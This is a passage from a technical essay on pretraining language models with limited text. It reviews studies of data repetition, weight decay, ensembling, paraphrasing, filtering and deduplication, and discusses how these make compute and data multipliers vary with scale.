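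In single-epoch training, however, strong weight decay gave a higher loss than the standard setting at every compute budget. Its compute multiplier relative to that setting when fresh text is plentiful, calculated from the laws that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to their single-epoch runs, is about 0.64 at 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP and 0.56 at 10^19 FLOP. A lab that tested the method in single-epoch training would reject it, since it wastes more than a third of the compute there.

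With only 250 million unique tokens, the result reverses. Lovelace and colleagues' law predicts that strong and standard weight decay are equally good at about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP (a multiplier of 1), and that strong weight decay is better beyond that. Their test runs agree fairly well. At 3 × 10^18 FLOP, strong weight decay was slightly ahead on perplexity and about level on benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, it reached a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for standard weight decay. Doubling the compute from 5 × 10^18 FLOP didn't help standard weight decay, and none of its runs on that corpus got below 22.9, so no finite multiplier can be calculated from these tests at a perplexity of 20.3.

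So the same change to the training method, at the same compute, is equivalent to losing almost half the compute on one corpus, but on another it produces an improvement that extra compute didn't match. No single multiplier is correct for both cases, which is a problem for an index that assigns one to each method. The level of compute at which the method becomes worthwhile also depends on the amount of unique text. In a wider comparison of four settings, the strong setting became the best choice at 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP with 100 million unique tokens, but with 400 million it did so only at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 13 times as much compute.

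A lab would have no reason to adopt strong weight decay while it had enough text. If it adopted strong weight decay later, the change would look like algorithmic progress in comparisons over time, even though the new method would be less efficient than the old one on fresh text.

### Measuring the value directly

Errors in a fitted law carry over to any effective-data figure calculated from it. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoid some of these errors by comparing repeated runs with a measured curve of single-epoch runs at the same model size. If a model trained twice on 1 billion tokens ends with the same loss as a model trained on 1.9 billion fresh tokens, each repeated token was worth 0.9 fresh ones. They made this comparison for five models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, trained on web text for up to 16 epochs.

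The second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as an epoch of fresh data at every training budget. After that, the value of repetition fell faster than the 2023 formula suggests. With 20 or fewer processed tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones on average after four or five epochs. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs. Under the 2023 formula, it would take around 25 epochs at any budget.

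In about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check, the loss was higher than after a single epoch on the same text. The extra epochs had negative value in those runs, and no formula based on a discount between 0 and 1 can represent a negative value.

Chai and Xiong's results support the form of the penalty in Lovelace and colleagues' law. The extra loss from repetition, compared with a run on fresh text, depended almost entirely on R · N/U, the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter. This explains why studies can disagree about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. On a fixed corpus of 1 billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed close to 4 on web text. *Larger Datasets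 Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title through a mathematical analysis of linear regression, a much simpler kind of model.

Researchers still disagree about how the value changes when a model trains on more tokens per parameter. Qin and colleagues, whose law covers paraphrased as well as repeated text, infer that it falls. Chai and Xiong find that it rises, and their measurement is more direct. When they instead estimated the value from a fitted law, small errors in predicted loss produced large errors in effective data, and the trend disappeared.

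Chai and Xiong's thresholds may be too low for ordinary training, because they trained without weight decay. In the 2023 study, a model with 146 million parameters did best after 59 epochs on 100 million tokens, far more epochs than their results would suggest for a corpus that small.

The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on each of seven sources, with 200 million unique tokens per source. After 16 epochs, the loss on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, but the loss on books had not risen. They think this is because code is more repetitive to begin with. But Lovelace and colleagues found that switching from FineWeb to its educational subset changed P by only 5%, perhaps because the two web corpora are too similar to show much difference.

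The order of the text can also change the loss. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same tokens the same number of times, but in some runs they repeated each chunk several times in a row before moving to the next. This raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing the repeats across epochs. Both kinds of run have the same N, U and D, so any formula that uses only those three quantities predicts the same loss for both.

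### Repeats inside a larger corpus

Most of a training corpus can be fresh while a small part of it appears many times. Deduplication misses some copies, and developers sometimes repeat text they consider valuable. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case using models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, trained on a deduplicated educational corpus. In every run with repetition, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once, and 10% from a smaller pool of documents repeated many times. The researchers varied the size of the pool and the number of repeats while keeping total compute the same.

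The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. The worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times for the largest model, and about 50,000 tokens repeated about 1,400 times for the smallest. Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that a very small pool does less harm because the model can memorise it using little of its capacity, and that a large pool repeated a few times is close to fresh text. The worst pool is large enough to take up much of the model's capacity and repeated often enough that training pushes the model to memorise it. They found the same pattern in a linear regression that lacked some of the relevant variables, so it is probably not unique to language models.

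At its worst, repetition raised the loss by 1.0% to 4.2%, depending on the model and training length. Chudnovsky and colleagues converted these increases into compute multipliers relative to runs without repeats. With 20 tokens per parameter, the worst case wasted 19% of the compute for the smallest model and 33% for the largest.

These figures are larger than the share of compute spent on repeated text. If the repeated tokens had been merely useless, the model would have learned from the other 90% and lost roughly 10% of its compute. The rest of the loss must come from the repeats damaging what the model learned from the fresh text. A method that assigns repeated tokens a value of zero or more would miss most of the loss.

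The exact percentages are uncertain because the conversion uses a three-constant curve fitted to only six runs. A 1% error in the distance between a model's loss and the fitted floor changes the compute estimate by about 3%. The 344-million-parameter model is closest to the floor, so an error in the floor affects its 33% figure most. Chudnovsky and colleagues report that this figure changed little when they left individual runs out of the fit. They treat the peak at intermediate repeat counts as the more reliable finding.

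### Counting compute on repeated text

These results all concern pretraining, where a model learns from large amounts of general text. In later training, repeating data can work better than adding new data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that when models learn from long worked examples of reasoning, many epochs on a small set can beat a single epoch on a larger one with the same number of training steps.

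In pretraining, a FLOP used on repeated text usually improves a model less than a FLOP used on fresh text. The difference is small for the first few epochs over a whole corpus, and an index of effective compute could ignore it there without much error. Beyond that, the index should give FLOPs used on repeated text a lower weight, which depends on the size of the model, the size and type of the corpus, the training method and how the repeats are arranged. The weight must be allowed to go negative, because some repeated text makes a model worse.

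An index that doesn't discount repeated text can make a shortage of data look like a decline in training methods. Suppose a lab keeps its training method the same and builds a larger model, but runs out of text and has to repeat its corpus 16 times. The model will perform worse than expected from its physical compute. A forecaster who infers a compute multiplier from that performance will conclude that the lab's methods have become less efficient, even though only the amount of fresh text per parameter changed.

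## Training runs on a fixed corpus with growing compute

In the experiments on repetition, researchers deliberately create a shortage of text by training on a small part of a corpus they could use in full. Whether leading labs face the same shortage depends on how much usable text exists and how quickly the amount used in their training runs is approaching that limit.

### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate leaves out poor text and adjusts for repetition, so it is closer to effective data than to a count of unique tokens. If trends continued, Villalobos and colleagues expected language models to use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers trained small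 models on unusually large amounts of text.

*Will we run out of data?* gives a median date of 2028, when a single run would need around 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The compute figure assumes 20 tokens per parameter, so the model would have 20 trillion parameters and training would take 6 × (20 trillion) × (400 trillion) = 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP. At 100 tokens per parameter, a developer would use up the same text with a fifth of the compute.

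An earlier forecast was too pessimistic. In April 2024, Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported that Stanford's AI Index had used Epoch AI's older work to warn that companies could run out of text within months. Epoch AI had already revised its forecast to another five or six years of public text. A year later, Apple's researchers put typical production runs at 15 trillion tokens or more, about a twentieth of the 300 trillion in Epoch AI's estimate of the stock. If compute grows fivefold each year and models train on 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens per run more than doubles annually and reaches 300 trillion in about 2029. Epoch AI's interval for the stock gives a range of 2027 to 2030.

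It is hard to check how short of new data the labs are, because reported token counts may include repeated tokens. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* that this might be true of the counts they collected from reports on open models. In mid-2026, researchers who study the data shortage still said that developers were entering it or were likely to enter it.

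Pretraining compute is growing much faster than the supply of text, though it is less clear when training runs will run short of new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites growth of 3% a year for web text and fourfold a year for pretraining compute. At those rates, the text doubles every 23 years and the compute every six months. Epoch AI's director gave Semafor a higher figure of 7% a year for data on the internet, which is still far slower than the growth in compute.

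Some developers are already short of text. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes language models trained only on Polish from before 1918. The corpus has 3.1 billion words, enough to train a model with 349 million parameters at about 19 unique tokens per parameter. Its developers also trained larger models with less text per parameter. More computing power would not have helped them much, and no new text from that period can be produced.

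### The lowest loss a corpus allows

A developer with a fixed corpus and growing compute can train a larger model, train for more epochs, or do both. Chai and Xiong found it best to increase model size and epochs at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute. Eventually, increasing either one no longer lowers the loss. They trained without weight decay, though, and note that where this happens depends on the training method.

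In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University looked for training methods that would get the loss as low as possible on a fixed corpus with unlimited compute. Their corpus was 200 million tokens from DCLM, a filtered web corpus. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, the lowest loss they reached was 3.75. Training a model with 300 million parameters for too many epochs made it worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of epochs for each.

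Their first change was stronger regularisation, the general term for techniques such as weight decay that limit overfitting. They tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs, until changing any one of them stopped helping. The best weight decay rose with model size, from 0.8 for 150 million parameters to 3.2 for 1.4 billion, or about 30 times the usual value. Larger models were now always better, and the losses fitted

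L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. An infinitely large model would reach 3.43. The largest model they trained was already within about 0.04 of that, so making it a thousand times larger would gain almost nothing.

The second change was ensembling, which combines the predictions of several models. Kim and colleagues trained copies of a model on the same text, varying only the order of the text and the initial parameter values, then averaged the copies' log-probabilities for each possible next token. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the 3.43 that a single model approaches as its size grows toward infinity.

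As the number of copies grows, the loss approaches 3.34, or 3.27 if each copy trains for more epochs with less weight decay. These changes make each copy overfit more, which may help the copies learn different features of the text. If both the number of copies and their size go to infinity, the estimated limit is 3.17.

To express these results as data multipliers, the researchers also ran the standard method on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. They fitted a curve of its best loss against corpus size and read off how much text the standard method would need to match each new result. It would need about 460 million tokens to reach a loss of 3.43 and just over a billion to reach 3.17.

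| Method, on 200 million unique tokens | Lowest loss | Data multiplier | Data multiplier without extrapolating to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 (1.4 billion parameters) |
| Strong weight decay, ensemble | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 (five models of 1.4 billion) |

### Data saved and compute saved

The gains in the table have no compute multiplier, because the standard method never got below 3.75 on 200 million tokens and no amount of extra compute would let it match the other two rows. It can match them with more text, so data saved is the natural unit for this experiment.

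The same methods would waste compute if text were plentiful. The best single model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained for eight passes over the corpus, which took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. A single pass over the same corpus, using a model with Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to tokens, would take less than a thousandth of that. A developer with the same compute and plenty of text could almost certainly get a better model by training 330 million parameters on 6.7 billion fresh tokens.

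The data multiplier is also fairly insensitive to errors in the loss. Kim and colleagues found that the limit of 3.43 varied by at most 0.02 across random seeds. On their curve for the standard method, a change of 0.02 in the loss changes a data multiplier by only 6% or 7%. The same error can change a compute multiplier severalfold when the loss is close to its floor.

The savings are less certain for real corpora. The curves for all three methods have similar exponents (0.23 to 0.24) and similar floors (1.89 to 1.96), which implies a constant data multiplier at any scale. But each curve is based on four corpus sizes, and most points on the ensemble curve are limits extrapolated from other limits. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is about 9,000 times larger than the largest one tested.

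An ensemble also takes more compute to run, since every member has to process every request. Kim and colleagues reduced this compute by distillation. They trained eight models with 300 million parameters each, sampled text from the ensemble without a prompt, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model from scratch on a mixture of the sampled text and the original corpus. This student, an eighth of the ensemble's size, reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of its size, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over that model. On the curve for the standard method, a loss of 3.36 corresponds to a data multiplier of roughly 2.8.

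Even with a single 300-million-parameter teacher, a student of the same size trained on the mixture matched the 3.43 limit. This is surprising because the teacher had learned only from the same 200 million tokens. Its sampled text added unique tokens and effective data, but no information from outside the corpus. The researchers point to a theory that the student acts as an implicit ensemble of its teacher and itself.

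Their largest data saving comes from mathematics. They continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a finished model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token corpus of mathematical web pages. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full corpus with the settings from an earlier study. The researchers report this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

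That comparison favors the ensemble because the earlier settings were poor. On the 4-billion-token sample, reducing the batch size (the amount of text per training step) alone raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5%. A run on all 73 billion tokens with the smaller batch might have beaten the ensemble, which would have lowered the data multiplier.

Any data multiplier depends on how well researchers tune the older method. In the 200-million-token experiment, tuning the weight decay accounts for a factor of 2.29 in the headline 5.17, so the ensemble's advantage over the tuned single model is a factor of about 2.3.

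### What a derived token is worth

Real training runs stop well short of infinite compute. Qin and colleagues fitted a law for how much a developer gains along the way. They use "derived tokens" for text made from an existing corpus, either by repeating it or by having a model paraphrase it. If a run reads U fresh tokens and D′ derived ones, their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U + ηD′)^β

where η is the worth of a derived token as a fraction of a fresh one.

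They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens and up to 120 billion derived ones. All the text came from Dolma-3, a public corpus, and the runs took over 250,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. For the paraphrases, a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote each document up to 16 times, in styles such as questions or tables. Their compute figures exclude this rewriting. To measure η, they fitted the constants of the ordinary law to single-pass runs, then solved for the η that reproduced each remaining run's loss.

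The worth of a derived token falls as the run reads more of them. With r = D′/U, the fitted formula is

η = (R*/r)(1 − e^(−r/R*))

so derived tokens can never add more than R* · U to the effective data. For repetition this has the same shape as the 2023 formula by Muennighoff and colleagues, but the ceiling R* now varies:

R* = K · (U/N)^ρ · N^σ

For repeated text, ρ is −0.42 and σ is −0.41, so R* drops by about a quarter each time model size doubles at fixed tokens per parameter, or tokens per parameter double at fixed model size. For paraphrases, the exponents are −1.52 and −1.30, so R* falls much faster. The table shows R* at 20 fresh tokens per parameter, calculated from the fitted constants.

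| Parameters | R* for repetition | R* for paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 100 million | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| 600 million | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

Paraphrasing can add more effective data than repetition for small models and less for large ones, with the two equal at about 94 million parameters. Allowing for uncertainty in the fit, Qin and colleagues are confident that paraphrasing is better below 50 million parameters and repetition is better above 190 million. The crossover also depends on the amount of text. At 600 million parameters, repetition is clearly better above about 8 tokens per parameter, but below that the uncertainty is too large to tell. These results apply to one rewriting model and one set of styles.

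For a fixed corpus, collecting the powers of N in the formula for R* gives R* = K · U^(−0.42) · N^0.01 for repetition, so a larger model on the same text has almost exactly the same ceiling. This is hard to reconcile with the runs of Lovelace and colleagues and of Chai and Xiong, in which larger models tolerated fewer epochs on the same text. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay up to 1.6, which may have protected their larger models. The intervals on ρ and σ are also wide enough that model size could have a real effect in either direction.

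The formula for paraphrases gives implausible results outside the tested range. It implies that a model with 30 million parameters could get at most 22 billion tokens of effective data from a 600-million-token corpus and its paraphrases, but only 16 billion if the corpus were twice as large. Reaching these limits would take far more than 16 paraphrases per document, so the experiments did not test them.

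### When a run becomes data-bound

The law lets a developer calculate when a run is data-bound. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens, the loss calculated from the fitted constants is 2.71 after one pass, approaches 2.36 with unlimited repetition, and would approach 2.02 with unlimited fresh text. Qin and colleagues call the run compute-bound between 2.71 and 2.36, because more passes still help. At 2.36 it is data-bound, and only fresh text can lower the loss further. At 2.02 it is model-bound and needs more parameters.

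About ten epochs would give this run 90% of the effective data that repetition can add. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion fresh tokens, R* is lower, and the compute-bound range shrinks from 0.35 to about 0.08. If the extrapolation is right, large models quickly become data-bound and gain little from repetition before then. The four-epoch rule of thumb would then suit models of around 3 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, and larger models should train for fewer epochs.

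The extrapolation is shaky, though. The researchers refitted the law to their two smallest model sizes and used it to predict the losses of models with 60 million to 600 million parameters. The typical error was about 8%. On a loss of 2.4 that is 0.19, more than half of the compute-bound range in the 600-million-parameter example, although the researchers describe the law as transferring cleanly. Letting R* vary improves the fit considerably over a constant ceiling, so the decline with scale is better supported than any particular value.

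Qin and colleagues list other limits. Any error in the single-pass law carries over into η, which is why the measured η was sometimes above 1. They tuned only the learning rate and weight decay in each run. They tested repetition and paraphrasing only separately, and did not try other sources such as self-distillation. Like the 2023 formula, their law cannot represent cases where repetition makes a model worse.

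### Coupling model size and data

Laws of this kind add a model term to a data term, as the Chinchilla law does, so in single-pass runs, doubling the corpus should lower the loss equally for small and large models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, doubted this, since a small model may lack the capacity to use the extra text. They trained five model sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on corpora of 100 million to 400 million tokens, and tuned the number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay for each of the 20 combinations. The gap in loss between the small corpora and the largest one widened as the models grew.

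They propose a law called SoftQ:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

When one term in the brackets is much larger than the other, it almost entirely determines the loss, so adding text barely helps a model that is too small. The constant ρ (unrelated to Qin and colleagues' exponent) sets how sharply the bottleneck moves from one resource to the other. Like the Chinchilla law, SoftQ has five fitted constants. It is a special case of the formula by Videau and colleagues, with the exponents tied together and unique tokens instead of processed ones.

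SoftQ fits this kind of experiment much better than the Chinchilla law does. When the researchers fitted each law to the three smaller corpora and predicted the losses on the 400-million-token corpus, the typical error was 0.006 for SoftQ and 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. On the single-model runs from *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the errors were 0.008 and 0.040.

A curve's good fit to small corpora is weak evidence that it will be accurate on large ones. For an infinitely large model, the SoftQ fit gives L = 0.306 + 2.249/U^0.125, where U is the corpus size in billions of tokens. On a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, this gives a loss of about 1.0, while the single-model curve of Kim and colleagues gives about 2.0. Both groups trained on DCLM text and fitted their own small runs well, and the differences between their setups are too small to explain the gap.

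Xu and colleagues used their law to measure the benefit of a training method in units of text. They added a second prediction task to the usual one, using a copy of the text with random tokens masked, which makes it harder for the model to rely on memorised passages. With 100 million training tokens and strong weight decay already in use, this lowered the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, but lowered the smallest model's loss by only about 0.006.

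The researchers estimate that on corpora of 200 million to 400 million tokens, masking is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. It also requires a second pass through the network at every step, which roughly doubles the training compute. If fresh text were available, training on 1.3 times as much of it would take less compute than masking, and the researchers present masking as a way to save data, not compute. The benchmark results are weaker evidence. The biggest improvement was 10 points on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, where the model rose from 45% to 55% and guessing would score 50%.

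### Diffusion models and sparse networks

The idea for masking came from diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens instead of predicting text from left to right. Different tokens are masked on each pass, so diffusion models can repeat a corpus many times before they overfit. Ni and colleagues calculate, from a law fitted to their own runs, that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before its loss rose. Most of the benefit may come much earlier.

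Ni and colleagues found that when fresh text is plentiful, a diffusion model makes the best use of a given compute budget with two to five times as much text as an ordinary model and a correspondingly smaller network. A lab training only on fresh text would therefore run out sooner with diffusion.

Earlier studies had reported that diffusion models beat ordinary ones on scarce text, but much of that advantage came from weak regularisation. Xu and colleagues trained models with 257 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens. With the usual weight decay, the loss was 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, it was 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the ordinary model. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the true loss, so this small gap doesn't show that ordinary models are better. The results suggest that a data multiplier for diffusion measured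 at the usual weight decay would have included a gain that tuning could have provided.

A similar problem affected "pre-pretraining", which means training a model on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before training it on language. In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity from one such method. The improvement vanished when they changed the random initial values of the token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token inside the network), because the change helped the model without pre-pretraining more than the model with it.

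In other experiments by Stern and colleagues, the benefit of artificial sequences depended on whether they took compute from a fixed budget or were added to normal training. With 100 million tokens of text and a fixed budget of 10^18 FLOP, repeating the text gave a lower loss than using any share of the budget for artificial sequences. When the sequences were added to normal training, two kinds lowered the loss at 50 million and 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by 1 billion. At 100 million tokens, those two kinds therefore saved data but not compute.

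Sparse training changes the network itself by keeping a fixed share of its parameters at zero throughout training. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) regularly changed which parameters were zero by removing the smallest and reviving others at random. They extended the 2023 repetition formula to allow for sparsity and fitted it to 500 runs with up to 16 epochs on at most 2.6 billion unique tokens. R* rose from 4.4 for ordinary networks to about 6.9 with half the parameters at zero. The maximum effective data from a corpus of U tokens therefore rose from 5.4U to about 7.9U.

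Wu and colleagues also report that, on 1.3 billion unique tokens, a sparse model matched the best ordinary model with about an eighth of the training compute. This counts only operations on non-zero parameters, and they acknowledge that current hardware and software often don't achieve the full saving. At the sparsity they used, about 60%, the saving would be closer to threefold if operations on zeros were counted too.

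The choice of target also makes the saving look large. Wu and colleagues compared the two at the lowest loss that an ordinary network can reach on that corpus. The multiplier would probably be smaller at a higher loss. At a slightly lower loss, which the best sparse models reach, it would be undefined because ordinary networks can't reach it.

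## Training runs on filtered and curated text

A developer who is short of good text can either repeat it or loosen the filter and train on text that a stricter one would have removed. A strict filter raises the value of the average token but leaves fewer tokens, so a long run has to repeat each one more often. The best filter therefore depends on the compute budget.

In the earlier example, a filter keeps the best tenth of a crawl, and each kept token is worth four raw ones. The table assumes a crawl of 1 trillion tokens and compares the effective data from the filtered and unfiltered corpora, measured in raw tokens, as the run gets longer. It uses Muennighoff and colleagues' discount for repetition with R* = 7.8, the value that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to their own runs.

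| Tokens processed | Epochs, filtered | Epochs, raw | Effective data, filtered | Effective data, raw | Filtered ÷ raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 trillion | 0.1 trillion | 4 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 1 | 2.5 trillion | 1 trillion | 2.5 |
| 4 trillion | 40 | 4 | 3.5 trillion | 3.5 trillion | 1 |
| 8 trillion | 80 | 8 | 3.5 trillion | 5.6 trillion | 0.6 |

A lab that tested this filter in a short run would report a multiplier of 4. In longer runs the filter would help less, and beyond about 4 trillion tokens the lab would do better without it. The exact break-even point means little, because it depends on an assumed value per token and on a discount that varies between studies.

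### Quality pools and half-lives

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, express this trade-off as a scaling law, which they describe as the first for web data of mixed quality and limited supply. They worked with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, and a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs from the web. One of their filters uses the same method as LAION, a public dataset, and keeps the pairs whose captions best match their images, about a tenth of the pool.

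After 128 million training samples, the model trained on a filtered tenth of the pool's pairs was 7.5 percentage points ahead of the model trained on the whole pool in average accuracy on 18 tasks. That amounted to ten passes over the filtered data and one over the whole pool. The lead shrank as training continued, and the model trained on the whole pool was better beyond 450 million samples, or about 35 passes over the filtered data and 3.5 over the whole pool.

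To predict such crossovers, Goyal and colleagues ranked the pairs by a quality score, split off the top four tenths as separate pools, and trained models on each pool alone. They describe a model's error y after n samples as

y = a · n^b + d

where b is negative and measures the pool's utility. For the best tenth b is −0.18, so doubling n removes about 12% of the error above the floor d. For the fourth tenth b is −0.10, and doubling n removes about 7%. Each pass over a pool moves its b closer to zero, and b halves after a number of passes that they call the half-life. After four passes, the best pool was less useful than the fourth pool was on its first.

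A mixture's utility is the average of its pools' utilities, and each pool's half-life grows in proportion to the number of pools. The half-life grows because CLIP learns by comparing each pair with others, and a bigger pool offers more comparisons. Goyal and colleagues use these two rules to predict the error on a mixture without training on it. For accuracy on ImageNet, they predict that the top tenth is best up to 100 million samples, the top fifth from 100 million to 350 million, and the top 30% after that. In their actual runs, the top tenth did best at 32 million samples and the top 30% at 640 million, which matches the predictions at both ends of the range.

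Under this law, a filter has no fixed multiplier even on fresh data, because quality changes the exponent. The crawl as a whole has b = −0.14, so the best tenth's data multiplier over it would roughly double with every tenfold increase in samples, until repetition started to reduce it. This is partly because the fit uses the same a and d for all pools, so a difference in quality can appear only in b and the half-life.

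The crossover points probably don't apply to language models. Goyal and colleagues note that CLIP models train for up to 30 or 40 epochs even on the largest datasets, while language models rarely train for more than three or four. They also warn that the crossover could come much later with a pool ten times larger, because the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size.

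### Ten epochs or one

*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison on text. Its strict corpus is DCLM-Baseline, and its loose corpus is a reproduction of RefinedWeb, a more lightly filtered web corpus. DCLM-Baseline is the top 10% of RefinedWeb's documents, as ranked by a small quality classifier. When both runs processed the same number of tokens, ten epochs on the strict corpus beat one epoch on the loose corpus at several compute budgets. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, which takes about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP.

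The result depends on weight decay. The table gives the largest models' scores on DCLM-Baseline, as a normalised average over 22 tasks.

| Epochs | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Doubling the weight decay recovers more than half of the score lost by training for ten epochs at the default setting. Even then, a model trained for ten epochs on a tenth of the text scores 2.7 points lower than one trained for a single epoch on fresh text of the same quality. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of epochs. This would mean tripling it for ten epochs, although doubling worked better in their own runs.

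Goyal and colleagues advise filtering less as compute grows, and the success of ten epochs on DCLM-Baseline is compatible with that advice. Both studies compared about a tenth of a dataset with the whole, and in both, ten passes over the filtered tenth gave better results than one pass over the whole. Goyal and colleagues' unfiltered image–caption pairs gave better results only after several passes over the whole pool, and Fang and colleagues didn't repeat RefinedWeb in this comparison. Fang and colleagues expect that when data is much scarcer than compute, a couple of passes over RefinedWeb would probably beat many over DCLM-Baseline. The runs by Mohri and colleagues support that expectation, since raw text gave better results once compute was large enough.

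The ratio of tokens to parameters also affects how often a strictly filtered corpus can be repeated. Fang and colleagues found that models with many training tokens per parameter could train on DCLM-Baseline for more epochs before their scores fell to the level of a single epoch on RefinedWeb. Larger models trained on the same number of tokens reached that level after fewer epochs. When DCLM-Baseline held fewer unique tokens than the Chinchilla ratio calls for, repeating it too often gave worse results than one pass over RefinedWeb. Strict filtering is therefore better suited to small, heavily trained models, which developers build to save on running costs, than to a very large model trained on the same text.

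A present-day production run of 15 trillion tokens would use DCLM-Baseline, which has 3.8 trillion, for about four epochs, well under ten. But the largest run in the experiment processed only a sixtieth as many tokens as that production run, and Fang and colleagues say their trends would apply to leading models only if they continued at larger scales.

### Copies inside the corpus

The figure of 3.8 trillion also overstates the number of unique tokens, because DCLM-Baseline contains many copies and near-copies of the same documents. Its makers removed duplicates only within separate portions of the crawl. Fang and colleagues found that duplicates made up 33% of the documents in a version built from a small part of the crawl and 83% in a version built from 20 times as many files.

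Labs usually test a filter on a small random sample of a corpus, which contains few duplicates even if the full corpus has many. Fang and colleagues measured the effect of this by training models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline. A model trained on a random sample scored 44.4. A model trained on a sample that kept whole groups of duplicates together, and so had the same share of duplicates as the full corpus, scored 34.1. A compute multiplier measured on the random sample would therefore be far too high for a run that used the whole corpus.

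Deduplicating the whole corpus before sampling gave a score of 41.7, lower than for a plain random sample. Pages that people often copy tend to be good, and full deduplication removes that evidence of quality. Keeping one copy of each document that had at least seven duplicates gave 45.8, although this rule discards over 96% of the corpus.

Whether deduplication helps can depend on the number of epochs. A 12-billion-parameter model trained on a deduplicated version of DCLM-Baseline scored 1.7 points lower than one trained on the original after one epoch, but 0.5 points higher after ten. Based on these scores, a compute multiplier for deduplication would be below 1 at one epoch and above 1 at ten. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the model trained on deduplicated data scored lower throughout.

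A developer can also repeat some documents more than others, instead of repeating everything above a single cutoff equally. Fang and colleagues tested this by drawing 138 billion training tokens from a pool of 280 billion that contained the usual share of duplicates. A model trained on the pool without further selection scored 34.1. A model scored 41.2 when documents with higher quality scores were given more copies, up to a limit of five, and 40.4 when the best documents were all repeated equally. With a pool of 3.8 trillion tokens, however, a single copy of each of the best documents worked at least as well. The scarcity of text therefore affects the best way to select it, as well as how strict the selection should be.

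### Does quality change the shape of the curve?

Repetition can make a filter's multiplier vary, but the multiplier might vary even if no tokens were repeated. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) makes an early claim of this kind. It credits earlier work on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories written by a model, with showing that better data can "dramatically change the shape of the scaling laws".

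Phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained for about eight epochs on 7 billion tokens of filtered code and textbooks written by GPT-3.5, and then on a small set of exercises. It solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short Python functions. StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of code, solved 33.6%. By the 6ND formula, StarCoder used about 230 times as much training compute as phi-1.

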